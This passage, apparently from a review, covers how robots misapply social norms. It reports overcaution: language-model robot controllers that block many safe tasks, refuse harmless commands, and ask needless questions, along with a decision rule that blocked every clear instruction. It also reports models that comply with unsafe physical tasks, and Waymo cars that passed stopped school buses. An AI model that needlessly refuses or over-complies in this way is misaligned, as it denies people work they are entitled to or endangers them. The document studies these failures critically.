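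A designer might make the detector even more sensitive to catch the last washroom. This would be worthwhile if it produced fewer than 99 false alarms in total, a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Near that limit, about 83% of activations would be spurious.

The result depends on how much harm is assigned to each of the two errors, which is hard to set. A needless ban on pictures matters little if the robot is only passing through, but it stops a robot sent to photograph the room from doing its job. If s rises to 10, the threshold rises to about 17%. Repeated errors may also do more harm than isolated ones, because people stop using a robot that keeps refusing. The people harmed may not be the ones who set the threshold. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that its cars "may briefly honk" in its lots, according to Futurism's *Incessant Honking*, and a neighbor who had heard them several times a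 day objected to the word "briefly".

The formula also assumes only two options, whereas a robot can often ask a person. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) presents a decision rule that lets a robot carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 2 for asking about it, so failing to ask adds 18. Asking about a clear instruction has a penalty of 1. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the same formula applies with asking in place of the norm, and the robot should stop and ask once the probability of "unsafe" exceeds 1/(1 + 18), or about 5%.

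Derner also shows that such a threshold can stop a robot from acting. One version of the rule had a language model classify each instruction ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Even when all ten answers were "clear", the rule reserved a little probability for each of the other three categories, because a unanimous vote can be wrong. In two of the six model configurations, it reserved about 4% or 5% for each, which was just enough to rule out acting, so the rule blocked every clear instruction.

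For one of them, this caution had little downside on household tasks, where 38 of 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. In two new settings, a production cell and an indoor delivery robot, all 42 such votes were right, so every question was needless. A better version of the rule, which also used the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, avoided the problem. It acted on none of the 142 unsafe instructions, but on household tasks it carried out only 72% of clear instructions at once, compared with 92% when the model just chose an action. All of these tests measured decisions about written instructions, not the movements of a robot.

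### From misplaced politeness to standing still

Spurious prescriptions tend to make a robot polite at the wrong moment, such as greeting someone in the middle of a phone call, or make it give unnecessary warnings like the horns. Spurious prohibitions make it refuse needlessly. For example, if the planner in the washroom test received the label "washroom" in a study room, it would reject a harmless command.

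A robot can obstruct people by misapplying a norm about their space. People waiting for an elevator stand close together and face the same way, so Haarslev and colleagues' navigation program could misclassify them as a group in conversation. The robot would probably steer around them, but a stricter program that banned such routes might leave it waiting in the corridor.

In the extreme case, a robot with enough spurious prohibitions will often stand still, because each added prohibition can only shrink the set of plans open to it, and standing still breaks very few prohibitions. This can do harm if the robot is blocking a doorway or carrying a patient's medication.

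These faults can easily go unreported because they look like caution. When a robot misses a norm, there is often a witness, such as the person it photographed. When it needlessly refuses a task, someone may just do the task by hand and assume that the robot had a good reason. The honking was conspicuous enough to reach the news and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, but the neighbors would not have noticed if the cars had waited silently for each other instead.

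Research on how people react to refusals has so far focused on justified ones. In *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), 54 people read about robots that received risky requests and rated their trust in the robots from 1 to 7. Robots that obeyed averaged 2.84, and those that refused averaged over 6. All ten requests were clearly risky, so the ratings don't show how people judge a robot that refuses for no good reason. People who can't tell that a refusal is unjustified may well trust the robot just as much.

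Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained four simulated agents to decide when to refuse. Under familiar conditions, the agents refused about 14 to 17 times per episode. With unfamiliar users and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates, they refused 25 to 31 times, and the two agents with explicit safety constraints refused most. Simulated trust, which was calculated with a formula, fell from at least 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the extra refusals may have been justified, because certain disturbances made harm more likely. But the agents identified justified refusals less accurately than under familiar conditions, so the increase wasn't purely a sensible response to greater danger.

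### How often robots refuse needlessly

A test for needless refusals has to include tasks that the robot should carry out. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, compared their own system, SafeGate, with two other safety systems and two language models on 83 safe tasks and 100 unsafe ones. They counted a task as blocked if the system refused it or asked for clarification.

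| System | Safe tasks blocked (of 83) | Unsafe tasks allowed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 6 | 0 |
| SELP | 12 | 26 |
| RoboGuard | 21 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 | 0 |

Most of the language models' blocks were questions, including all 40 of GPT-4o's. The models treated routine commands such as "bring the towel from the shelf" as ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have had a perfect score on a test with only unsafe tasks. RoboGuard let through more dangerous tasks than SafeGate and also blocked more safe ones, so a system that lets dangerous tasks through isn't necessarily permissive with safe ones. SafeGate's developers designed the benchmark, and both language models are now old.

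In the HomeGuard tests, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini flagged 55% of 272 safe household scenes as unsafe. The newer Gemini 3 Pro flagged 25%, and the larger of their own two models flagged 13%. GPT-4o-mini also flagged 88% of the hazardous scenes, but its explanation matched the actual hazard in only 39%. It may therefore have flagged some dangerous scenes because of something harmless in them.

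Other tests show the opposite tendency. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,512 household pictures with a safe and an unsafe instruction. For example, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on a windowsill beside the curtains is not. On average, the 13 models in the main comparison approved 88.1% of the safe instructions and caught only 30.1% of the unsafe ones. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro wrongly flagged 7.5% of the safe instructions and caught 39.3% of the unsafe ones. In the HomeGuard tests, Gemini 3 Pro caught 87% of the hazards. The difference is probably partly because the HomeGuard pictures show the hazard itself, such as a metal bowl in a microwave, while the GuardianBench pictures look harmless until one considers the instruction. A model's rate of needless refusals therefore depends heavily on the test.

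Models that direct robots also often act when they should hold back. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), the best model held back on only 39% of the 6,069 instructions where it should have, and a model built for robots held back on 16.5%. Sun and colleagues found that leading models refused 73% of harmful requests in text, but six of them refused in 18% of trials when they controlled the position of a physical robot's grippers. Neither benchmark can measure needless refusal, because a robot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

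A lower threshold would not correct all of these misses. One of the harmful tasks in the robot experiment was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. The models complied in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them. Even a 2% threshold won't stop a model that doesn't consider a hazard at all, though it may well make the same model hesitate over the towel.

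## Norms that stay on after the setting has changed

A hospital robot that keeps chiming at a patient's bedside has failed to switch off a norm that was right a few seconds earlier, in the corridor.

A stale norm differs from an outdated one, which the community has given up. When many Europeans stopped shaking hands in 2020 because of COVID-19, a robot that kept offering its hand would have needed its stored norms updated. Deleting the chime norm, by contrast, would only cause a new fault, because the robot would miss that norm on its next drive down the corridor.

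A norm can stay on for several reasons. It may have no condition for ending, or the robot may check its context only when it makes a plan. The robot may also enter a new setting before it updates its estimate of the context. If a language model does the planning, an old instruction may still be in its memory.

### The life cycle of a norm

Research on multi-agent systems, in which independent programs interact under shared rules, gives each norm a life cycle. Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments*, developed one for automated contracts, such as those between a car insurance broker and a repair company. Each norm has a type (obligation or permission), a target, an activation condition, an expiration condition, and a condition that shows whether the target is complying. The norm has no force until its activation condition holds.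 The system then creates an instance of the norm for that case, which binds the target.

A norm instance stays active until its expiration condition holds, even if its activation condition no longer does. Some norms need this. For example, a robot that spills water should warn people until the floor is dry, although the spill lasted only a second. But suppose the chime norm activates when the robot enters a corridor, and its designer leaves out the expiration condition because it seems obvious that the norm ends at the next door. The robot would then chime in every room for the rest of the day.

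The simpler norms in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* can't go stale in this way. Each consists of a type, a condition and an action, and the condition is checked again in each situation. In the paper's example, three robots serve six offices, and a norm forbids them to enter an office that another robot occupies. The ban on an office ends when the robot inside leaves, so the norm needs no expiration condition. However, these norms can depend only on facts about the present, so the warning about the spill would work only if the robot kept track of whether the floor was still wet.

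A more detailed life cycle also covers what happens after a violation. de Brito, Hübner and Boissier (2019), in *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management*, describe a model that Panagiotidi and colleagues published in 2013. It writes a norm as

n = ⟨α, c_a, c_m, c_d, c_r, c_t⟩

where α is the agent that has to comply. The other five parts are conditions for activation (a), maintenance (m), deactivation (d), repair (r) and timeout (t). In one example, an agent that is driving must not cross a red light until it stops driving, and if it does cross one, it must pay a fine before a set time. An instance of a norm changes state as follows:

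- It becomes active when c_a holds and c_d does not.
- An active instance becomes deactivated when c_d holds.
- An active instance becomes violated when c_m no longer holds.
- A violated instance becomes deactivated when c_r holds, or failed when c_t holds.

Under these rules, once an agent has violated a norm, only repair or a timeout can end it, so the norm can persist after the agent leaves the setting. Suppose a robot disturbs a patient, the required repair is an apology, and the norm has no timeout. If the robot leaves without apologizing, it still has a duty to apologize. It could return hours later and apologize to a different patient in the same bed.

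Obligations can also stay active too long, and deadlines prevent this. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), a norm that has come into force persists until the agent obeys it, violates it or reaches its deadline. Without a deadline, a robot that must announce a delivery to a patient who has gone to surgery could keep that duty indefinitely. In *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021), an agent violates an obligation if it hasn't met it by the deadline, but fulfills a prohibition if it hasn't broken it by then.

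A deadline can also serve as a rough substitute for an expiration condition. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) counts each norm's deadline from the end of the action that activated it. Suppose a robot must be quiet for ten minutes after entering a patient's room. If the visit lasts five minutes, the norm is stale for the five minutes after the robot leaves. If it lasts fifteen, the norm expires while the robot still has five minutes left in the room.

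Roles can also end. de Brito and colleagues ask what should happen to an agent's obligation to bid in an auction once the agent no longer counts as a bidder. The same question arises when one hospital robot takes over from another as a visitor's guide. The first robot should stop waiting for the visitor at every corner, but it will do so only if its norm of waiting depends on still being the guide.

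| Part of the norm | Fault it helps prevent | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiration or deactivation condition | The norm outlasts its setting. | The robot chimes at the bedside. |
| Deadline | A prescription stays on because the robot never fulfilled it. | The robot keeps trying to announce a delivery to an absent patient. |
| Timeout for repair | A duty to make amends never lapses. | The robot apologizes to the wrong patient. |
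| Condition tied to the role | The norm outlasts the robot's role. | The robot keeps waiting for a visitor whom another robot is guiding. |

Even a robot with a perfectly written expiration condition will chime at the bedside if it believes that it is in the corridor.

### Plans that outlast their setting

In the system built by Jackson and colleagues, the planner gets a new place label only when a plan is requested. The place-recognition module keeps producing labels between requests, so the robot can act on an old label even though the module has already produced the correct one.

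Suppose the robot is in the corridor when someone tells it to report the occupants. The planner receives in(corridor) and returns the usual three steps: make a noise, take a picture and report. None of these steps moves the robot, so the planner treats it as being in the corridor throughout, and the ban on pictures in the washroom has no effect. Now suppose the robot enters the washroom after making the noise, perhaps because a person pushes it out of the way. Unless something triggers replanning, the robot will then take the picture in the washroom.

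This is a deduction from the design. Jackson and colleagues did not test it because their system never carried out its plans. A version that compared the current label with the plan's label before each step could stop in time.

In this example, the outdated label causes a missed activation because the washroom's prohibition never takes effect. Moving in the opposite direction, from the washroom to the corridor, produces a stale activation. The planner's last result stays available until the next request so that the robot can explain a refusal without planning again. If the robot refused a command in the washroom and reused that result in the corridor, it would refuse a harmless command because of a norm that no longer applied.

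The planner can account for some changes of setting in advance. If driving into the washroom were a step in the plan, and the planner's model included the resulting change of location, the planner would apply the ban to every later step. The danger comes from changes outside the plan, such as a push or a patient falling asleep. Replanning whenever the label changes would cover these cases too, provided that the label changes promptly and doesn't jump back and forth.

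### A context estimate that lags behind the robot

Sensors misread places, so a robot that acted on every reading would keep changing its norms. It can instead use a filter, which combines readings over time to update the probability of each context. Filtering delays the switch to new norms when the setting changes, and a small example with invented numbers shows how long the delay can be.

Let p be the probability that the robot is in a patient's room and not in the corridor. Between readings, the filter allows a 2% chance that the robot has moved from one to the other. This changes p to

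q = 0.98p + 0.02(1 − p)

The sensor reports "room" 80% of the time in a room and 30% of the time in a corridor. After a reading of "room", the new probability follows from Bayes' rule:

p = 0.8q / (0.8q + 0.3(1 − q))

The robot approaches the doorway with p at 1%. It then enters the room at 0.7 meters per second, taking one reading per second, and every reading is "room".

| Reading after the doorway | Distance into the room | Probability of "room" |
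|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 m | 7.5% |
| 2 | 1.4 m | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.1 m | 43.6% |
| 4 | 2.8 m | 67.5% |
| 5 | 3.5 m | 84.3% |
| 6 | 4.2 m | 92.8% |

If the robot switches norms once "room" is more likely than not, it switches at the fourth reading, 2.8 meters inside. If it waits until "room" is 90% likely, it switches at the sixth, 4.2 meters inside, and by then it may have chimed all the way to the bed. These distances are the best case, because on average one in five readings taken in a room will wrongly be "corridor" and prolong the delay.

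Raising the filter's switching probability from 2% to 20% per reading makes it detect the room sooner, but also makes it too sensitive to wrong readings. p now passes 50% at the second reading, 1.4 meters inside. But even after a long run of "room" readings, p levels off at about 88%, and a single "corridor" reading brings it down to 43%. The robot would drop the room's norms about every six seconds and usually pick them up again a second later. With the original 2%, it takes three wrong readings in a row to bring p below 50% after a long run of correct ones. With 20%, p would also never reach 90%, so a robot that waited for that level would never switch.

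Flicker is likely to be worst at doorways, where the sensor picks up parts of both spaces. A robot that pauses there to let someone pass might chime, fall silent and chime again. If each change of label also triggers replanning, the robot may keep discarding plans before it can carry them out.

A robot can reduce flicker by using two thresholds, much as a thermostat does. For example, it could switch to the room's norms when p rises above 90% and back to the corridor's when p falls below 10%. Between the two, it keeps the norms it already has. This makes the robot slower to drop old norms. With the 2% filter, after a long stay in the room, it would drop the room's norms at the fifth "corridor" reading, 3.5 meters down the corridor. With a single threshold of 50%, it would drop them at the third, after 2.1 meters.

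Different norms can need different thresholds. Under the rule from the discussion of spurious activations, a norm should activate at about 2% if missing it is 50 times as bad as applying it needlessly. If the norm of quiet had that threshold, the robot would activate it at the first "room" reading, 0.7 meters inside. Even if the chime norm were still active then, the robot could let the norm of quiet override it. But the robot would also fall silent in the corridor after a single wrong reading, which could startle someone who relies on the chime to step aside.

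A floor plan can remove much of the delay in switching norms when a robot moves between places, because a robot that knows its position can prepare to switch as it approaches a door. It does not help when the setting changes around the robot, as when a patient falls asleep or visiting hours end.

### Old instructions in a language model's memory

A robot that plans with a language model may have no list of active norms from which a program could delete one. The model works from a text that contains its instructions, the conversation so far and the robot's observations. Suppose a nurse tells the robot at noon to keep its voice down because the patient is asleep. By two o'clock the patient is awake, but the nurse's instruction is still in the text. Unless the model infers that the instruction no longer applies, the robot will keep speaking quietly to a patient who may be hard of hearing.

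People often don't say when an instruction stops applying, because the reason for it makes that clear. "Keep your voice down, she's asleep" implies that the robot may speak normally once she wakes up. A robot that records only "keep your voice down" loses both the reason and the condition that ends the instruction.

An explicit cancellation makes the model's task easier, but the old instruction usually remains in the text too, and the model may later receive one without the other. Some systems store notes and retrieve only those that resemble the current situation. A search for notes about speaking to the patient might return the noon instruction but miss a later note that "she's up now", which doesn't mention voices. A system that condenses its history into a summary might also keep the rule and drop the cancellation. If it drops the rule while the patient is still asleep, the robot stops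 following the norm too early.

These faults follow from how such planners work, but it takes experiments to find out how often a given model commits them. A sound test needs two versions of the same scene, one in which someone gives the rule and later cancels it, and one in which nobody ever gives it. If the robot whispers more in the first version, the canceled rule is still affecting it. Without the second version, a tester could mistake a general tendency to whisper in hospitals for a failure to stop following the rule.

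Designers could also have the robot keep its norms in a separate list, each with a condition for ending, and give the model only the active ones at every step. The robot would still have to recognize that the patient is awake, but it would no longer depend on the model to connect two remarks made hours apart.

People make similar mistakes. Psychologists call it a mode error when a person does what would be right for one state of a device while the device is in another, such as typing a password with caps lock on. The robot that takes a picture in the washroom makes much the same mistake, since its plan suits a setting it has left. People also sometimes act on intentions they have already completed. Someone who has finished a course of tablets may reach for the packet at breakfast the next day, because breakfast has been the cue all week. In laboratory experiments, some participants still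 press a key when a cue word appears, although the experimenter has told them the task is over.

The person at breakfast knows the course is finished and will probably put the packet down after a moment's thought. But a robot whose norm has no expiration condition has no such knowledge to recall, so prompting it to check its active norms would not help.

### Early release and the school buses

Early release, in which a robot drops a norm that still applies, is the opposite error to a stale norm. Reducing one often increases the other. For example, a short deadline or a fast filter makes a norm less likely to go stale but more likely to end too soon. Early release can have more serious consequences than a misplaced chime, because some norms matter most just before they end.

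Stopping for a school bus is such a norm. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. The norm visibly ends when the bus switches off its red lights and folds in its stop arm. Until then, children may be crossing the road.

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses that were still displaying these signals. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a media report of an incident in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. The car came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then drove around its front and along its other side. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents, according to an email from Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office. In one Austin incident, reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles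 Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars also have a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. From the outside, this looks like early release, where the car recognizes the bus, applies the norm and drops it too soon, but the mechanism Waymo describes is different.

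On this account, the rule to stay stopped remained active, but the car gave priority to another rule. It probably shouldn't have been applying that other rule at all, since a bus that has stopped to load children is not waiting for the car to move. The case seems to combine a spurious activation with a wrong ranking of two norms. Waymo's fix corrected the ranking, so that a car no longer puts getting out of the way above staying still for the bus. The company installed the fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

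A later incident fits early release better. The National Transportation Safety Board describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind the Waymo followed.

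If the car was applying the school-bus rule while it waited, the wrong answer led it to release the rule too early. But it may have stopped only as a precaution, without fully activating the rule, which would make the error a missed activation. The published facts fit both readings, and the investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. In either case, a person gave the car the wrong information, so asking for help doesn't protect a robot from releasing a norm too early if the helper misjudges the scene.

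When Waymo announced the recall in December 2025, it believed its software fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal reports that the new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo says it has received no citations involving school buses since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

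Waymo's explanation covers the behavior it fixed in November 2025, and the later incidents may have other causes. In some of them, the car may have dropped the rule to stay stopped too early, but seeing it pull away too soon isn't enough to establish that. Investigators would need the car's internal records to see whether the rule was still active when the car began to move.

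## Spaces where several settings hold at once

A robot can recognize a place correctly, switch its norms promptly at the door and still behave badly, because some places are more than one setting at a time. A patient's hospital room is a bedroom, but nurses and doctors also work there, relatives visit, and sometimes a team rushes in to keep the patient alive. In a blended setting like this, the label "patient's room" is accurate but doesn't determine which norms apply.

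### Treating the room as only one thing

Suppose the medication robot has a separate norm set for each of these uses and activates only the one that seems most likely. The table shows how each choice could go wrong. These failures are inferences from the norms, not observed incidents.

| Setting the robot picks | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | It waits in silence until the patient wakes up. | The dose is late. |
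| Workplace | It says the patient's name, the drug and the dose aloud, so that people can catch a mix-up. | A visitor learns what the patient is taking. |
| Place to receive visitors | It stays outside so as not to interrupt the conversation. | The patient doesn't know that the medication has arrived. |
| Emergency | It backs out to leave the floor clear. | The alarm came from a loose sensor, and the patient gets no medication. |

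In a real emergency, following any of the other three norm sets could put the robot in the way. For example, it might wait at the bedside for the patient to take the cup while the staff need the space.

The breach of privacy is probably the hardest of these errors to undo. Some drugs treat only a few conditions, so a visitor who hears the name of an HIV drug may learn the diagnosis. Yet the room is also a workplace, where naming the drug is a sensible precaution.

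The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "frame" for a person's understanding of what is going on in a situation, and "misframing" for getting it wrong. A passerby who breaks up a quarrel that turns out to be a rehearsal has misframed it, though their actions made sense given what they thought they saw. The medication robot makes a slightly different mistake. It correctly identifies the setting as a workplace but treats it as only a workplace.

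In a hypothetical case from robot ethics, a robot makes the same mistake without moving between places. A hospital patient tells a companion robot some life-altering news about their health, and the robot reacts cheerfully. Cheerfulness suits a companion's visit, but the news has made this visit a serious occasion as well, even though the room and the people in it are the same. A robot that still treats the visit only as a friendly chat keeps applying the norm of good cheer, which is now stale, and misses the norm of responding with gravity. A better camera would not help much, because the cue is in what the patient said.

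### Norms that only a combination produces

If choosing one setting leaves out norms, the robot can instead activate the norms of every setting that holds. This works as long as the norms don't affect each other. For example, the robot can keep quiet because the room is a bedroom and steer clear of the drip stand because the room is also a workplace.

Adding together the norms of each setting fails when the combination changes what is appropriate. Suppose a hospital wants its robot to name the drug aloud on every delivery, but to show the name on its screen instead when a visitor could overhear. A visitor's arrival then cancels the norm of speaking and creates the norm of using the screen. Neither setting alone includes the screen norm, because nobody else is listening during an ordinary delivery and there is no drug to name during an ordinary visit. A robot that simply adds the norms for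 visits to the norms for deliveries will name the drug aloud, which is a spurious activation, and miss the norm of using the screen.

So Due, the set from the earlier comparison of active and correct norms, is not always the sum of the norms for each setting. The robot needs a way to represent how the settings interact.

### Dividing the room into variants

In their 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues suggest dividing broad contexts such as "patient's room" into variants, for example entering the room when the patient is alone, with a doctor or with a visitor. The variants share many norms, but each also activates some of its own. Designers can define some variants and their distinguishing features in advance, and the robot has to learn others while working.

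The paper uses the same idea for norms that seem to contradict each other, such as the norm of quiet and the norms of announcing a delivery and answering a patient's question. Malle and colleagues note that there are many formal ways to reconcile such norms and that all of them depend on telling the variants apart. They mention two ways to write the variants down, as conjunctions of features or as nested conditions. For the medication robot, these might be:

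- Conjunctions: "in a patient's room, be quiet" and "in a patient's room and delivering medication, announce yourself"
- Nested conditions: "in a patient's room, if delivering medication, announce yourself; otherwise, be quiet"

In the version with conjunctions, both norms apply during a delivery, so the robot also needs a rule for conflicts, such as applying the more specific norm. The nested version avoids the conflict, but its "otherwise" switches off the norm of quiet for the whole delivery, so the robot could announce itself politely and then let the medication drawer slam. A nurse would more likely say a few soft words and stay quiet the rest of the time. To do the same, the robot needs an exception that covers only the announcement, or a norm that limits its volume without requiring silence.

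A short list of variants can also leave out a combination. For instance, the doctor and the visitor may both be in the room, and the doctor may need to know exactly what the robot has brought while the visitor should not hear it. A robot with variants only for "doctor present" and "visitor present" has to pick one, which repeats the original problem on a smaller scale.

Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, because n yes-or-no features give 2ⁿ variants. Three features, such as whether a doctor is present, whether a visitor is present and whether the patient is asleep, give 8. Ten features give 1,024. Most of these variants would have nearly the same norms, so designers would write general norms and exceptions rather than 1,024 complete lists. But they would still have to check whether the exceptions interfere with each other, and ten features can form 45 pairs and 120 groups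 of three.

The robot also has more chances to make a mistake when it has to judge more features of a room. If it judges each feature correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get three features all right in about 86% of cases, but ten in only about 60%. Many of these errors would be harmless, because a misread feature matters only if it changes a norm relevant to what the robot is doing. Still, finer variants don't automatically produce better behavior.

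### Keeping several settings active

A robot could instead keep a separate bundle of norms for each setting and run several bundles at once. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, provide the parts for such a system. They define an institution as

I = ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

that is, a set of artifacts (the objects involved), roles, actions, and norms that connect them. A "grounding" then links the institution to a real place. When children play football in a meadow, for example, two trees can serve as goalposts and one child becomes the goalkeeper. The same institution can regulate a match between robots if the grounding is changed.

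The grounding lets one object serve as several artifacts, but each agent gets only one role. If a whole hospital room were a single institution, a robot there could be a courier or an assistant to the nurse, but not both. Separate institutions for deliveries, nursing and visits would avoid this restriction, since the robot could have a different role in each.

The framework does not yet explain how institutions combine. Tomic and colleagues point out that children playing a game at school must still follow the school's norms, but they leave the relation between such concurrent institutions to further work. They tested their system on one institution at a time, including a game in which a runner has to visit letters on the floor and say a word that begins with each one. If children played this game in a school hallway while the school required silence there for an exam, no plan could satisfy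 both institutions, and the robot would have to rank their norms, for example by deontic force. Even a complete ranking would not produce a norm that neither institution contains, such as showing the drug's name on the screen.

Designers could also let a situation belong to several categories to different degrees. *SONAR*, a control system for social robots, does this with fuzzy logic, which replaces yes-or-no membership with a number from 0 to 1. In an example from Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024), a distance of two meters counts as "medium" to a degree of 0.7 and as "low" to a degree of 0.5. These numbers are degrees of membership rather than probabilities, and they don't have to add up to 1. A membership of 0.5 in "bedroom" can mean that the room is partly a bedroom, even if the robot has no doubt about what the room is, whereas a probability of 0.5 would mean that the robot is unsure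 whether it is a bedroom. Fuzzy logic therefore suits blended settings better than the probability filter discussed earlier, in which the robot could be in the room or in the corridor but not both.

SONAR's rules link distance to a social meaning, and that meaning to behavior. A short distance suggests a personal situation, which calls for a low voice, and a medium distance suggests a social one, which calls for a medium voice. At two meters, both rules apply in part, and the robot would speak at a volume in between.

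A compromise like this makes sense for volume, distance and speed, but not for actions that a robot either performs or doesn't, such as disclosing a diagnosis. If it names the drug at medium volume, a visitor two meters away still hears the whole name. Some of SONAR's own rules also conflict. The robot should speak softly in a personal situation, but loudly when it is a subordinate. If a superior told it a secret, both rules would apply, and the list doesn't rank them.

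Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested SONAR with 25 adults, who each talked to two versions of Nao, a small humanoid robot. One version used SONAR's norms and the other worked as a plain chatbot. In one task, the participant put on a captain's hat, and the robot was supposed to treat them as its superior. In another, they told it a secret. Participants enjoyed the SONAR version more and trusted it more, but it also took more initiative in conversation, so the norms may not account for the whole difference. More importantly for blended settings, each participant was alone with the robot, and SONAR's published rules don't cover the presence of a third person.

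The system's learning component also drops the gradations, assigning each set of observations only to the interpretation with the highest degree and breaking ties at random. If a situation were equally personal and social, chance would decide which of the two the robot learned from.

The remaining option is the feature-based design described at the start. It suits many blended settings because the robot never has to choose between "bedroom" and "workplace". A sleeping patient triggers quiet, and an infusion pump triggers care with the tubes. But this design misses norms that depend on a combination of features. The medication in the robot's drawer triggers the norm of naming the drug, and the visitor triggers a greeting, but neither alone triggers the norm of using the screen. Designers could add a trigger for the pair, but then they are listing combinations again, and the number of combinations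 grows as before.

### Who is within earshot

The visitor case is easier to analyze as a question about information than about what kind of place the room is. *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) summarizes the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on whether information flows in line with the norms of its context. To judge a flow, Nissenbaum asks who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is passed on. When the robot names the drug to a patient who is alone, all five are appropriate. If a visitor is in the room, the same words about the same person also reach the visitor, which adds a recipient.

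Nilgar and colleagues tested a robot that adapts to this change. They gave 40 adults a short Japanese lesson with a tabletop robot. Partway through, another person came in and sat about two meters away. The robot later mocked the participant's pronunciation and handwriting in two scripted comments that had nothing to do with how well the participant had done. It said the comments aloud to half the participants. For the other half, it first looked around for another person, turned its body and screen away from them, gave a short spoken cue and displayed the comment in silence.

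| Average rating (1 to 7) | Comments spoken aloud | Comments shown on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's awareness of privacy | 3.36 | 5.84 |
| Robot's social competence | 3.53 | 4.85 |
| Participant's own embarrassment | 3.85 | 2.75 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the difference in embarrassment was not, and the study was too small to detect any but large effects. Some participants in the second group still felt awkward, either because the other person could watch them perform badly or because the comments were rude. Similarly, if a hospital robot turns the screen away, the name of the drug is hidden, but the visitor can still see that the patient needs medication.

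The experiment was also limited because the researchers assigned people to the two groups alternately, not at random, and did not measure how much the bystander could hear or read. Only 12 of the 20 people in the second group believed that the robot had noticed the bystander, although all 20 had seen it look around. One of them wrote that it turned its face "for no reason". A patient might likewise think a robot is broken if it suddenly turns away and falls silent.

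The tutoring robot's method is still a promising way to handle the growing number of variants. It checked for only one feature, the presence of another person, just before each comment for which that feature mattered. A medication robot could likewise check who can hear before it names a drug and ignore the other nine features for the moment. This resembles the earlier proposal to look up prohibitions when the robot considers an action. But the check has to be thorough. The tutoring robot swept its head about 45 degrees to each side and needed to detect the other person in three consecutive frames. On a ward, a similar sweep could miss a patient in the next bed who is behind a curtain but can hear every word.

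Looking for bystanders creates its own privacy problem, because the robot has to point a camera at people who may not want it to. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), which combines a research review with focus groups, identifies monitoring bystanders without their consent as a particular concern in hospitals, where many of them are vulnerable. Nilgar and colleagues reduced the problem by processing the images locally and deleting the participant's stored profile after the lesson. A hospital could also avoid the check by having the robot default to the screen on every delivery, but this would disadvantage patients who can't read the screen.

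A robot often needs to know who is present as well as whether anyone is. When it brings a woman her medication, it should probably name the drug in front of a daughter who manages her tablets, since the daughter may catch a mistake, but it should not do so in front of a visiting colleague. In the tutoring study, people who already knew the bystander reported about 1.1 points more embarrassment on average than those who did not, though the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a robot should not assume that disclosure is safer in front of someone the person knows.

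*CONFIDANT* (2022) presents a controller that uses the topic of a conversation, its emotional tone and the relationships between the people involved to decide what a robot may share. The researchers derived its rules from one crowdsourced study. In another, 95 people compared a robot that used the controller with one that had no privacy controls, and rated the first higher for privacy awareness, social awareness and trustworthiness. A robot with no privacy controls is a weak baseline, however. To use the controller in a hospital, a robot would first have to find out how the visitor is related to the patient.

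The message itself can also change what is appropriate. *Context Matters! Identifying Social Context Factors and Assessing Their Relevance for a Socially Assistive Robot* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Lugrin and colleagues, 2020) reports three online studies on when a robot should deliver a message or reminder to its user, set in a smart kitchen (101 participants), a smart living room (96) and a smart office (96). The researchers varied whether the message was urgent and whether it was sensitive, and asked in which situations people would want the robot to deliver it.

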